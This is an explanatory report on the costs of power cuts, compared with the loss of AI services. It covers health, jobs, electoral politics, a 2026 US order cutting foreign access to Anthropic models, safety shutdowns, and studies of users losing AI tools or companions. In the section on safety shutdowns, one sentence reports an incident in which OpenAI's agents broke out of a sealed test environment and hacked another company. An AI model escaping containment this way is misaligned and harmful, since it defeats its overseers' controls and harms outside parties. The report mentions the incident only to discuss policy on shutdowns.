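Power cuts put all patients at risk in clinics without adequate generators. In Ghana, Apenteng and colleagues (2018, discussed by Budlender) found that deaths inside health facilities rose by 43% for each day the power was out for more than two hours. They did not claim to have shown that the cuts caused the deaths, and clinics with many outages may have been worse in other ways. UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, writes that a man died in November 2023 after a clinic in South Africa's Limpopo province turned him away, reportedly because of a power cut. SALDRU's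 *Less load shedding?* cites studies that link load-shedding to house fires and to more children in hospital.

Long cuts also stop the pumps that supply water, and the taps can stay dry after the power returns. A household with a generator can still run out of water if the town's pumping station doesn't have one.

The evidence on schooling is weaker because it is self-reported. In the Gauteng survey, 55% of households in the poorest neighbourhoods said load-shedding had significantly affected children's homework or exam preparation, compared with 35% in the richest. Similarly, 60% of people in the poorest neighbourhoods said they had become much more afraid of crime, compared with 35% in the richest. Many better-off families also reported problems, which is unsurprising because most had neither solar panels nor a generator.

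### Do small firms and their workers lose more?

The studies of Indian factories and Ghanaian garment makers suggest that small firms do lose more. Evidence on jobs is more mixed.

*Watts Happening to Work?* (Bhorat and Köhler, 2024) matched South African labour surveys from 2008 to 2023 with records of load-shedding. Compared with periods without cuts, the share of working-age people with a job was 0.8 percentage points lower at stage 3 and 2.4 points lower at stage 6. But at stages 1 and 2 it was about one point higher. Power cuts are very unlikely to have created those jobs, so other changes in the economy probably distorted the figures for the higher stages as well.

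In this early analysis, workers in large firms did worse on employment, hours and pay, while those in small firms lost only hours, but lost more hours than workers in large firms. Bhorat and Köhler also cite Mensah (2024), who found that outages reduced employment by 4.7 to 13.5 percentage points in a sample of African countries, with larger effects on skilled jobs. Both findings are evidence against the idea that power cuts mainly hurt workers at the bottom of the labour market.

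The published version, *Watts happening to work?* (2025), has better evidence because it uses Cape Town's reduced power cuts, as Budlender did. Fewer power cuts meant more jobs and longer hours. The gain in jobs did not differ by firm size, but only workers in small firms gained hours. So small firms seem to pass more of the loss on to their staff as shorter hours, without being any more likely to cut jobs.

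How much a power cut hurts informal workers depends largely on their trade. A woman who sells tomatoes at the roadside may not notice a cut, while one who sells chicken from a freezer at home can lose her stock. No employer shares that loss, and she may have no savings to restock.

### Why willingness to pay misleads

Averages hide most of the differences in who bears the cost. The average Lebanese household went without any power for nine hours a day, but about one in 40 had no power at all on 30 or more days in three months. In Cape Town, the effect of power cuts on deaths is clear among people aged 65 and over, but Budlender can't distinguish it from zero when everyone aged five and over is counted together. If a fifth of an island's workers have jobs that need electricity and those people work 25% less, total work falls by only 5%.

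Another problem with the value of lost load is that what people would pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose a poor Lebanese family earns $100 a month and a rich one $1,000, and both spend the average share for their group on a generator subscription. The poor family pays $88 and the rich one $210. Judged by spending, electricity is worth more than twice as much to the rich family, although the poor family gives up four times as large a share of its income. A family that can't afford a subscription spends nothing, so judged this way, electricity appears to be worth nothing to it.

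A utility that sends power wherever customers would pay most for it will tend to cut off the poor, and an AI company that rations access by price will tend to do much the same. Spending on power does partly reflect how much people lose in a cut, since a home with two light bulbs may lose less in an hour than one with a freezer and an electric stove. One remedy is to give more weight to each dollar lost by a poor person, but how much more is a moral judgement. Utilities and researchers can avoid part of the problem by also reporting hours without any power, hours of work lost and deaths, separately for rich and poor areas.

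## What political consequences do cuts have?

People who live with power cuts can rarely switch to another grid, but they can vote against the government or protest. Commentators often say that power cuts decided an election, usually without much evidence. There is better evidence that politicians fear losing votes over cuts, because they send extra electricity to places where they need support.

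### Ghana, South Africa and Madagascar

Ghana's president, John Mahama, nicknamed "Mr Dumsor" after the country's power cuts, lost his bid for re-election in December 2016 by about 44% to 54%. His share of the vote fell by about six percentage points from 2012. National totals can't show how much of that fall was due to the cuts, though many commentators concluded that they had beaten him. Surveys had recorded plenty of anger about electricity when the cuts were at their worst. But the cuts had mostly ended months before the vote, and the same years brought high inflation, corruption scandals and a bailout from the International Monetary Fund. Any grudge had faded by December 2024, when voters returned Mahama to office with about 57% after a worse economic crisis under his opponents.

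In South Africa, the African National Congress (ANC) fell from 57.5% of the vote in 2019 to 40.2% in May 2024 and lost its majority for the first time since 1994. Load-shedding had stopped two months before the vote, and some of the ANC's opponents suspected Eskom of burning extra diesel to prevent cuts until polling day. But load-shedding did not resume until eight months after the election, which doesn't fit that theory.

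Surveys generally found that South Africans worried more about unemployment than about electricity. The voting figures also suggest a cause other than electricity. A new party led by the former president Jacob Zuma won 14.6% of the vote, close to the 17 points the ANC lost. It did best by far in Zuma's home province, KwaZulu-Natal, although the whole country had power cuts. Zuma had been president during earlier rounds of cuts, so his party was an unlikely choice for anyone voting mainly about electricity. The cuts may still have persuaded some ANC supporters not to vote.

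The link is clearer in Madagascar, because the protests there began over water and power cuts, in the capital, Antananarivo, on 25 September 2025. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his energy minister and then the whole government. By then at least 22 people had died, according to the UN's human rights office, and protesters were demanding that Rajoelina resign. On 11 October an army unit that had helped him take power in 2009 sided with the protesters. He left the country, and one of the unit's colonels took over.

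Power cuts started the protests in Madagascar, but the government fell because soldiers changed sides. Only about a third of Malagasy people have electricity at all, and many cities elsewhere have had long cuts for years without a coup.

Nepal's 2025 social media ban is a closer parallel to losing an AI service. On 4 September the government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, for failing to register with it. Police shot and killed protesters on 8 September, the government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The ban was only part of the cause of the resignation, because many of the protesters were at least as angry about corruption, and the deaths enraged many more people.

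### Extra power at election time

It is easier to measure what governments do with electricity than why people vote as they do. In *Election cycles and electricity provision*, Baskaran, Min and Uppal (2015) studied special elections in India, which fill a single seat between general elections. They included only elections held because a member had died, since a death is unlikely to be related to how much electricity an area needs. They used satellite images of lights at night to estimate the electricity supply in about 4,000 state constituencies.

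Constituencies became brighter in the year of a special election and then returned to normal. The increase was larger where the previous race had been close, where the ruling party or its allies had held the seat, and where the state government had only a narrow majority. IGC's *Political distortions in the Indian electricity sector* gives the example of Atrauli, in Uttar Pradesh. Satellites detected light in 26% of its villages in 2003, 72% in 2004, when it held a special election, and 24% in 2005. Atrauli is an extreme case, and it is not part of the main comparison because the seat's previous member had not died.

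The extra power came from other constituencies, which became darker. The economy of the surrounding district did not grow measurably faster. The satellites can't detect electricity that runs irrigation pumps or factories during the day, so the study may miss some of what governments do for voters.

Governments can also offer voters free electricity. Min and Golden's *Electoral cycles in electricity losses in India* examined four decades of records from Uttar Pradesh. Electricity losses, which include theft and unbilled power, tended to rise just before state elections. The ruling party was more likely to keep a seat where losses had risen. Mahadevan's *The Price of Power* (2020) compared areas that a party had narrowly won with areas it had narrowly lost in a large Indian state. After the election, the winning party's areas used more electricity but the utility billed them for less.

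Politicians who control scarce electricity evidently think it is worth using for political advantage. That doesn't prove that free electricity wins votes, since parties may send it to loyal areas that they would have won anyway.

### Electricity as a right

Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* that supplying electricity nobody pays for ends up causing power cuts. When people believe that everyone deserves electricity whether or not they pay, officials tolerate theft and unpaid bills. The utility then loses money on every unit it sells. Once the government can no longer cover these losses, the utility limits them by supplying fewer hours of power. Everyone on the same line loses power together, so households that pay get no better service than those that don't, which gives paying households less reason to continue.

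In the Indian state of Bihar, the electricity utility saves money by cutting power because it loses money on what it supplies. For every 100 kilowatt-hours it buys, at a total cost of $6.80, about 10 are lost in the wires and another 20 go to people who never get a bill. Customers don't pay for about 10 of the remaining 70. The price is also below cost, so the utility collects only about $2.30. Government subsidies could raise this to $5.80 if they arrived in full and on time, but they often don't. Even if they did, the utility would lose at least $1, before counting the cost of the grid itself.

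Burgess and colleagues surveyed 7,071 households in rural and small-town Bihar. Only 10% thought they were likely to be penalized for paying late, and only 8% for connecting to the grid illegally. On a sample of power lines in similar areas, customers paid for an average of 38% of the value of their electricity and had power for about 17 hours a day. Lines where people paid in full got slightly fewer hours of power than lines where they paid nothing.

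Poor households in Bihar spend three times as much on mobile phones as on electricity. This suggests that many of them can pay for a service when the supplier is able to cut them off, so poverty alone may not explain why electricity bills go unpaid. It is harder to tell whether people stopped paying because they saw electricity as a right or because the service was bad. Burgess and colleagues describe a circle in which unpaid bills and bad service make each other worse. Even if they are right, a government has to decide whether to improve the service or collect the bills first.

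The circle also varies between countries. In Pakistan and Accra, areas that pay more reliably still tend to get more hours of power, although customers in poor neighbourhoods who pay their bills get fewer hours because their neighbours don't. Some countries, such as Nigeria, simply have too few power stations.

An AI provider can close the accounts of people who haven't paid without slowing service for their whole neighbourhood. But a government that promised everyone cheap AI without paying for enough chips would still end up with tight usage limits.

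### Who gets the blame?

The political consequences of cuts probably depend a great deal on who owns the utilities. The state owns the main utilities in Ghana and South Africa, so voters who are angry about power cuts have an obvious reason to blame the government. Chile's grid is mostly privately owned, and President Gabriel Boric publicly blamed the companies after the blackout of February 2025.

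Users of an AI service may get the same error message whether an engineer made a mistake or a government ordered the cut. In June 2026 Anthropic said immediately that the US government had ordered the cut, so foreign politicians complained about Washington.

In other cases, it is less clear who decided to cut the service. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes how Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. The company later corrected this statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. SpaceX, by contrast, limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet without any order from Washington. Chavez wants the US government to name the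 legal authority behind any cutoff it orders, so that it can't pass the decision off as the company's own.

There is little direct evidence on how notice and fairness affect blame. A published schedule should reduce anger because it lets people plan, but it also makes cheating easier to catch. Volunteers in Accra caught it by comparing the schedule with the hours of power they got.

The June order gave no notice, but foreign officials complained mostly that it singled out foreigners. The European Commission's early response was to warn against discrimination, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). In practice Americans had lost the same models, so the Europeans were objecting to the order's intent rather than its actual effect.

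### How other governments reacted

The order strengthened the case for policies that some governments already wanted. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She said the episode showed why Europe needed to depend less on foreign technology. The Commission had proposed laws for that purpose earlier in June, when Virkkunen said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Canada had also already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies, according to Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

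Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France three days after the order. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports French president Emmanuel Macron's argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could shut off at any moment. Macron also said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of the most advanced models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026).

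India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended as a guest. He said that democratic countries must have access to models that can protect their critical computer systems, according to his office's website (PMIndia, 2026). The official summary doesn't mention the American order.

Some of this was about access that the allies had never had. Mythos can find weaknesses in banks' software, but no European bank had been able to use it even before the order, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Reuters reports that delegates and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban on foreigners. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an official from the United Arab Emirates said that partners should help to set such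 controls instead of having them imposed.

In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign and asked mainly for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models. He did not get even an informal guarantee, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*.

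Other countries did somewhat better. The US assured India that India would keep its access to advanced AI, according to OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). American officials also called their promise to keep supplying chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", Chavez reports, though the promise depends on the country meeting security terms.

The EU eventually got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), but this does not guarantee that it will keep it. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on advanced models had only tightened since the G7 summit, although the government had lifted the June order.

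Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, finds that the allies are pursuing both independence and better access to American models, and doubts whether they can do so indefinitely. In the short run this is reasonable, since building their own computing capacity will take years and they need the American models in the meantime.

### Was it a "kill switch"?

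Reiners argues that European fears were overblown. He calls the order a "kneejerk response" to a suspected flaw in the model's safeguards, and says officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He adds that the White House could coerce its allies without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to stop selling.

The details mostly support him. The order covered every foreign national and named no target country. The government made no public demand that an ally could have met to get the models back, and it lifted the controls 18 days later. Chavez also describes the order as a general withdrawal from foreign markets rather than an action against anyone in particular.

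That is only partly reassuring, because a country that loses a service when officials panic about something else can't negotiate as it could under deliberate pressure. It can only wait. The order also showed that the US government can make a company withdraw a model within hours, and a later government could use the same power for coercion. Reiners accepts that Washington wants to keep the right to use its dominance when convenient. He thinks it should guarantee access anyway, because the fear of losing American AI pushes customers towards other suppliers, including Chinese companies.

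Chavez explains that no American company can give such a guarantee, because a government order overrides its contracts. The president could promise restraint, but the laws that permit cutoffs would remain, and the next president could withdraw the promise. He therefore wants Congress eventually to write the limits into law.

The closest precedent for removing the off switch from an AI service is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The US stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it decided that future satellites would not have that capability. Removing the switch would be much riskier for AI, because someone may need to shut the service down for safety.

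### Does reliance make a safety shutdown harder?

Electricity companies also have to decide when to cut power for safety. In October 2019 the Californian utility PG&E cut power to more than two million people because strong winds could have made its lines start fires. The governor criticized the company, and the state regulator later imposed a $106 million penalty, largely for failing to warn customers properly. PG&E kept using shutoffs but made them smaller.

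In August 2023, Hawaiian Electric had no programme for shutting off power in high winds. It left the lines in Lahaina on, and a fire that began with a broken line killed 102 people. The company pointed out that electricity also ran the pumps that supplied water to firefighters.

PG&E probably cut the power because it had more to lose by leaving it on. Its equipment had started a fire that killed 85 people in 2018, and its liability for fires had driven it into bankruptcy. A supplier without that kind of liability is tempted to avoid complaints now and hope nothing goes wrong, as Eskom did when it postponed maintenance in 2023.

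When users rely heavily on an AI model, shutting it down can be the wrong decision as well as an unpopular one. Suppose a flaw in the model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage within a week, which is an expected cost of $200 million. If a week without the model would cost users $50 million, the government should shut it down. If users relied on it so heavily that they would lose $500 million, the government should leave it on and look for a narrower fix.

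The political problem arises when the shutdown would cost only $50 million. The people who lose that money know who gave the order, but nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. A minister may therefore refuse to order a shutdown that is clearly worthwhile, especially just before an election.

David Collingridge described a more general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change while few people depend on it, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, users' protests delayed OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o by six months.

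Macron's argument at the G7 also implies that shutdowns become harder as exports grow, because each shutdown scares off foreign customers. But the US government did shut down Fable 5, a leading American model, even though this harmed the company and the government's own plans for exporting AI. This is weak evidence about how reliance affects such decisions, because the model had been on sale for only three days.

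One way to avoid the problem is to review a model and decide whether to allow it before anyone depends on it. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026), acting US commerce secretary in 2013, calls for an organised, legally backed system for reviewing models in place of "haphazard lurches". But reviews won't catch everything. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked another company. A government might want to stop a model quickly after such an incident, even if the model had passed a review.

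Chavez would let the US cut off allies only for specific reasons, such as a serious security breach. The US would normally have to give notice and try throttling first, and would have to keep AI systems running where an ally relies on them for essential services such as health care. These rules make sense for a dispute over sanctions, but less so when the model itself is dangerous, because notice gives attackers time to exploit a flaw, and a hospital's copy may have the same flaw as everyone else's. His proposal includes a faster track for narrowly defined emergencies, but even that track would keep essential services running.

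Clear rules could also make justified shutdowns more effective. Chavez warns that every visible cutoff gives allies another reason to replace American technology, and Reiners thinks many will be tempted by Chinese open-weight models. If careless cutoffs drive users to these models, which nobody can withdraw once they have been downloaded, a later justified shutdown won't affect those users.

A fallback makes a safety shutdown cheaper, as the older Claude models did when Fable 5 went offline. In the example above, if an older model could do 90% of the work, a week's shutdown would cost $50 million instead of $500 million, and the government should then order the shutdown.

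## What happens to users when AI is taken away?

A government deciding whether to shut down a model needs to know what the model's users would lose. The losses researchers have measured so far are mostly small. An outage delays some work, people who can switch to another model barely slow down, and people who put effort into their work with AI often keep part of what they gained from it. Students who let AI do the thinking and people attached to a particular chatbot fare worse.

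### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The ban ended late that month after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Researchers could compare Italy with neighbouring countries, which had no ban, using daily records of people's work from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

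Suppose Italians publish 100 programs in the week before a ban and 90 in the week after, while French output falls from 100 to 95. If Italian output would otherwise have fallen as much as French output, the ban reduced it by five programs, not ten. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. They thought people had probably lost time finding ways around the ban, because Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks jumped.

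The "output" that halved was the chance that a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to install. About 2.4% of users did so on an average day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Releases are so rare that the margin of error is wide, from a fall of about 9% to one of about 90%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Three broader measures of those users' activity showed no clear change, and neither did any of the four measures for everyone else. If a ban had no effect, eight independent tests would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

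A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used more than 36,000 users, added Spain and no longer treated releases as the main measure. The paper found no significant change in overall output. Without ChatGPT, less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on GitHub in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users did slightly worse at the routine task of closing "issues", which are reported bugs and requests. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%, though the evidence for this is statistically weak.

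Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT in 2023 gave beginners code with faults they couldn't spot. It may also have distracted them.

The researchers first found that the ban halved output, but when they studied the same ban with a larger sample and broader measures, they found no overall effect. The first result was the most striking of several the data could have produced, and it came from one type of user doing something rare. Other early estimates of the losses from AI outages deserve the same suspicion, especially those released within weeks of the outage.

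Even the later version covers only the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months, including the whole ban. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

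In this study, beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Both findings could be right if beginners gain from a few days without AI's bad advice but miss its help over a month. The two teams also measured output differently. Until someone reconciles their results, the Italian ban is poor evidence about which users suffer most.

It also probably understates what a ban would do now. ChatGPT was then four months old and wrote much worse code than today's models. Italians could still use GitHub's Copilot coding assistant, and they could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

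The ban affected finance too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, so that news about a company could not explain any difference between the two groups. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, particularly for companies that few analysts followed. Traders usually demand a wider gap when they are less sure what a share is worth.

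### An afternoon without ChatGPT

Ordinary outages let researchers study many brief interruptions to AI services. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) estimates that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest it. It was also larger for companies owned by many institutions that trade frequently. Small investors seem to behave similarly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates that their trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages.

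A 6% fall in trading doesn't mean a 6% loss, because an investor who waits two hours may still make the same trade, and when one investor misses a chance to buy cheaply, another avoids selling too low. The public does lose if share prices take longer to reflect the news, and Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI made prices more informative in the long run.

Cheng told Lee that people needn't fear an outage of one tool shutting down the market, because big institutions also use its competitors. That is reasonable for most outages, but three of the four largest services failed together on 3 September 2026.

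### Bots that nobody finished writing

More recent evidence comes from Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). Some traders there write bots that profit from small price differences between exchanges. The record shows when someone releases a new bot and what each bot trades. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, combined this record with a list of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers in 2025 and 2026. This let Wu separate the effect of an outage on people writing bots from its effect on bots already running.

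The table shows what happened to the number of traders releasing new bots when Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption.

| Day | Traders releasing a new bot, as a share of normal | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 67% | 49% to 92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57% to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51% to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90% to 169% |

Wu suggests that the second dip consists of bots that traders were still writing when the service failed and would have released two days later. Over the first three days, the shortfall adds up to 85% of a normal day's releases. Traders seem to have made up about a quarter of that on the fourth day, when releases were 23% above normal. They may have caught up further after that. There may also have been no rebound, because the margin of error for the fourth day includes the normal level. On Base, a cheaper network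 built on top of Ethereum, the clearest effect was a 12% fall two days after a disruption.

Trading bots that were already running traded at 99% of their normal rate across all AI outages. They must act within milliseconds, and a call to a language model takes several seconds, so they can't use one for each trade. A shop whose support bot calls a model for every customer is more exposed to an outage.

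The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so the link between an outage and a missing bot is an inference. In one comparison, liquidations, in which bots sell off the collateral of borrowers whose loans have become too risky, also fell to about a quarter of their normal number during outages. Liquidations shouldn't depend on AI, and Wu doesn't explain the fall. If outages happened to coincide with quiet markets, that could account for some of the missing bots too. However, the same traders kept releasing other kinds of program at close to the normal rate, which is evidence against that explanation.

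### Nineteen days without the best model

When Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, other models remained available. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never tried Fable 5. Hua could often tell which model a developer had used because Claude Code can label the work it helps with.

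The measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that were merged into the program within a week. While Fable 5 was available, 82% of these developers' labelled pull requests listed it. During the suspension, under 1% listed it and three-quarters listed Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of programming ability. But access to it raised the share of pull requests merged by only 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers also did not slow down during the suspension, opening 5.0 pull requests a day compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release. One alternative calculation, which gave each developer equal weight, found a gain of 3.6 points from Fable 5, but the others found no clear effect.

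This measure would miss a lot. Before the release, these developers already merged 93% of their pull requests, so a better model had little room to improve the figure. In a sample Hua checked, authors merged 95% of the requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer thought the work was finished, but it doesn't show whether the work was good or how much of the developer's own time it took.

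Three days is also too short to come to depend on a model. But Hua also looked at five ordinary upgrades in 2026, when developers chose to move to a newer Claude model, and found no rise in the share merged after those either. A likely explanation is that people mostly ask AI to do coding tasks that the older model can already do.

When Fable 5 came back, it appeared on only 27% of the same developers' labelled pull requests. Its stricter safety filter may have deterred some developers. Others had presumably found they could manage without Fable 5.

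The two studies suggest that an eight-hour outage of a whole provider can disrupt work more than losing its best model for 19 days. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different people and measure different things, but it makes sense. A developer who loses one model can pick another from a menu, while one whose coding tool has stopped responding may just wait.

### Four working days with no model at all

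Public records of code and trades don't show how people felt or which tasks they dropped. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, studied this directly at KAIST, a South Korean university. They asked 11 frequent users of language models to go without them for four consecutive working days. One didn't follow the rules, which left ten. Participants wrote a diary entry when they felt the urge to use a model, at least five times a day, and were interviewed for about an hour afterwards.

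Participants postponed some tasks and abandoned others. One graduate student said she had been putting things off and would start on them now that the study was over. Another participant gave up on organising information, which she would normally have left to a model. People also accepted lower standards. A student who always had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they didn't need to be perfect.

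Participants underestimated how long work would take without AI, and one, a private English teacher, had to rearrange her schedule or work late. They found searching the web laborious because they had to think up keywords and piece the answer together themselves.

Participants could ask colleagues instead, but they worried about being a nuisance. Korean has a slang term, "finger prince" or "finger princess", for someone who asks others about things that are easy to look up. Two who did ask found that people helped more than a language model would have.

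Losing AI also had benefits. Participants said they understood their work better when they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and several felt the results were more their own. With less time, they had to decide which tasks mattered most to their profession. One student concluded that she was a researcher, not a developer, and that learning to code without AI wasn't worth her time.

A study of ten people can show how an outage disrupts a working day, but not how much work a country would lose. Six of the ten were students, all ten were in South Korea, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their dependence on AI. The participants reported only their own impressions, and nobody measured how much they produced or how good it was. They also knew when the four days would start and end. Putting off a task does little harm if the AI is sure to be back on Friday, so a sudden cut of unknown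 length would probably be worse.

People who can't do without AI may also refuse to join studies that require them to stop using it. One participant said she would have stayed out of the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. As reliance grows, volunteers for a week without AI will increasingly be the people who need it least. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI's effect on programmers' productivity, has had similar problems with who takes part in its experiments, which tasks they include and whether they follow the rules. It has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

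### Do people end up worse than before they had AI?

A worker who loses AI may be slower than they were with it but still faster than before they had it. More worryingly, people may do worse than if they had never used AI, because they have lost skills or never learned them.

The best workplace evidence is encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and with it agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. When the system failed unexpectedly, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. The advantage was greatest for agents who had used the assistant longest and followed its suggestions most closely.

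Support work suits this kind of learning because customers keep asking the same questions, and an agent who has seen a good answer 50 times can give it from memory. The assistant had learned from the company's best agents, and in effect it passed their habits on to the others. A programmer or lawyer who faces a new problem each day has less chance to learn this way.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested a less repetitive task. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, and asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group had help from an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI.

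| Participants | Gain from AI during the task | Advantage over the no-AI group once AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 1.24 standard deviations | 0.17 standard deviations |
| More educated | 0.83 standard deviations | Small and not statistically significant |

The less educated group kept about a seventh of its gain. Neither group did worse than people who had never had the assistant. Among heavy AI users, those who worked hard on the task did much better in the follow-up than those who made little effort, although both had done well on the task itself. The researchers didn't assign effort levels, so the hard workers may have been more capable or more interested to begin with. The experiment also took about 21 minutes on average and measured what people had understood about one problem, so it can't show what years of relying on AI do to a person's skills.

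Other experiments have found harm. Cruces and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), Shen and Tamkin (2026) and Liu and colleagues (2026) as evidence that people who use AI to avoid working problems out can perform worse later without it. Bastani and colleagues found that Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam, taken without it, than classmates who had practised without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who had AI help while learning to use an unfamiliar code library scored lower on a quiz about the library than those who did not.

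Differences in practice may help explain why these results differ from the support agents'. The agents read each suggestion, dealt with the customer themselves, and saw the same problems repeatedly, whereas a student who copies an answer doesn't practise working it out. Both experiments also tested people on material they had only just met, so they show that AI can stop someone from learning a skill, not that it erodes a skill the person already has.

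The best-known evidence of skill erosion comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before the AI arrived. However, the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to use AI at random, so the patients may have changed or the doctors may have been busier. A few months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though habits of attention could change that quickly.

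In the diary study, all ten participants said that language models had hindered their learning or skill development. One junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some of this may be modesty, and none of them could know how skilled they would have become without AI.

If the main danger is that people never learn to work without AI, outages will become more disruptive as those who trained before AI retire. Today a team that loses its coding assistant often has someone who remembers how to do the job by hand, but a team that has never worked without AI may not.

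### Losing a companion

A more capable model may be no replacement for an AI that someone uses for companionship. Replika, an app whose users create a virtual friend or partner, removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Many users complained that their companion had become cold or seemed like a different person. The following month, the company restored the old behaviour for users who had joined before the change.

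Soulmate, a similar app, closed altogether later that year. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which reviews research on such losses, reports that some of the 58 users who gave Banks written accounts around that time experienced the shutdown as a death.

Attachment also helps explain the protests that delayed OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Disrupted Companionship* cites Lai's analysis of the #Keep4o campaign, which found that some users relied on the model for practical work while others saw it as an irreplaceable companion. They also cared about having a choice. Shortly before the final withdrawal, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, that could still be several hundred thousand.

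The developers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 because they wanted working code and either model could write it. But someone who has confided in GPT-4o for a year wants the same personality back. A company that measures only the quality of answers will miss this and expect such users to be pleased with an upgrade.

Warning people before they lose access to an AI seems to help. In one experiment described in *Disrupted Companionship*, an immersive conversation with an AI ended either suddenly or after a warning. People who were warned felt less loss, and the warning helped more attached people the most. Losing an experimental conversation is milder than losing a relationship of several years, so the result may not carry over in full. Other research in the review found that people's reactions depend on who they think caused the change, whether it is final and whether they feel they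 have any say in it.

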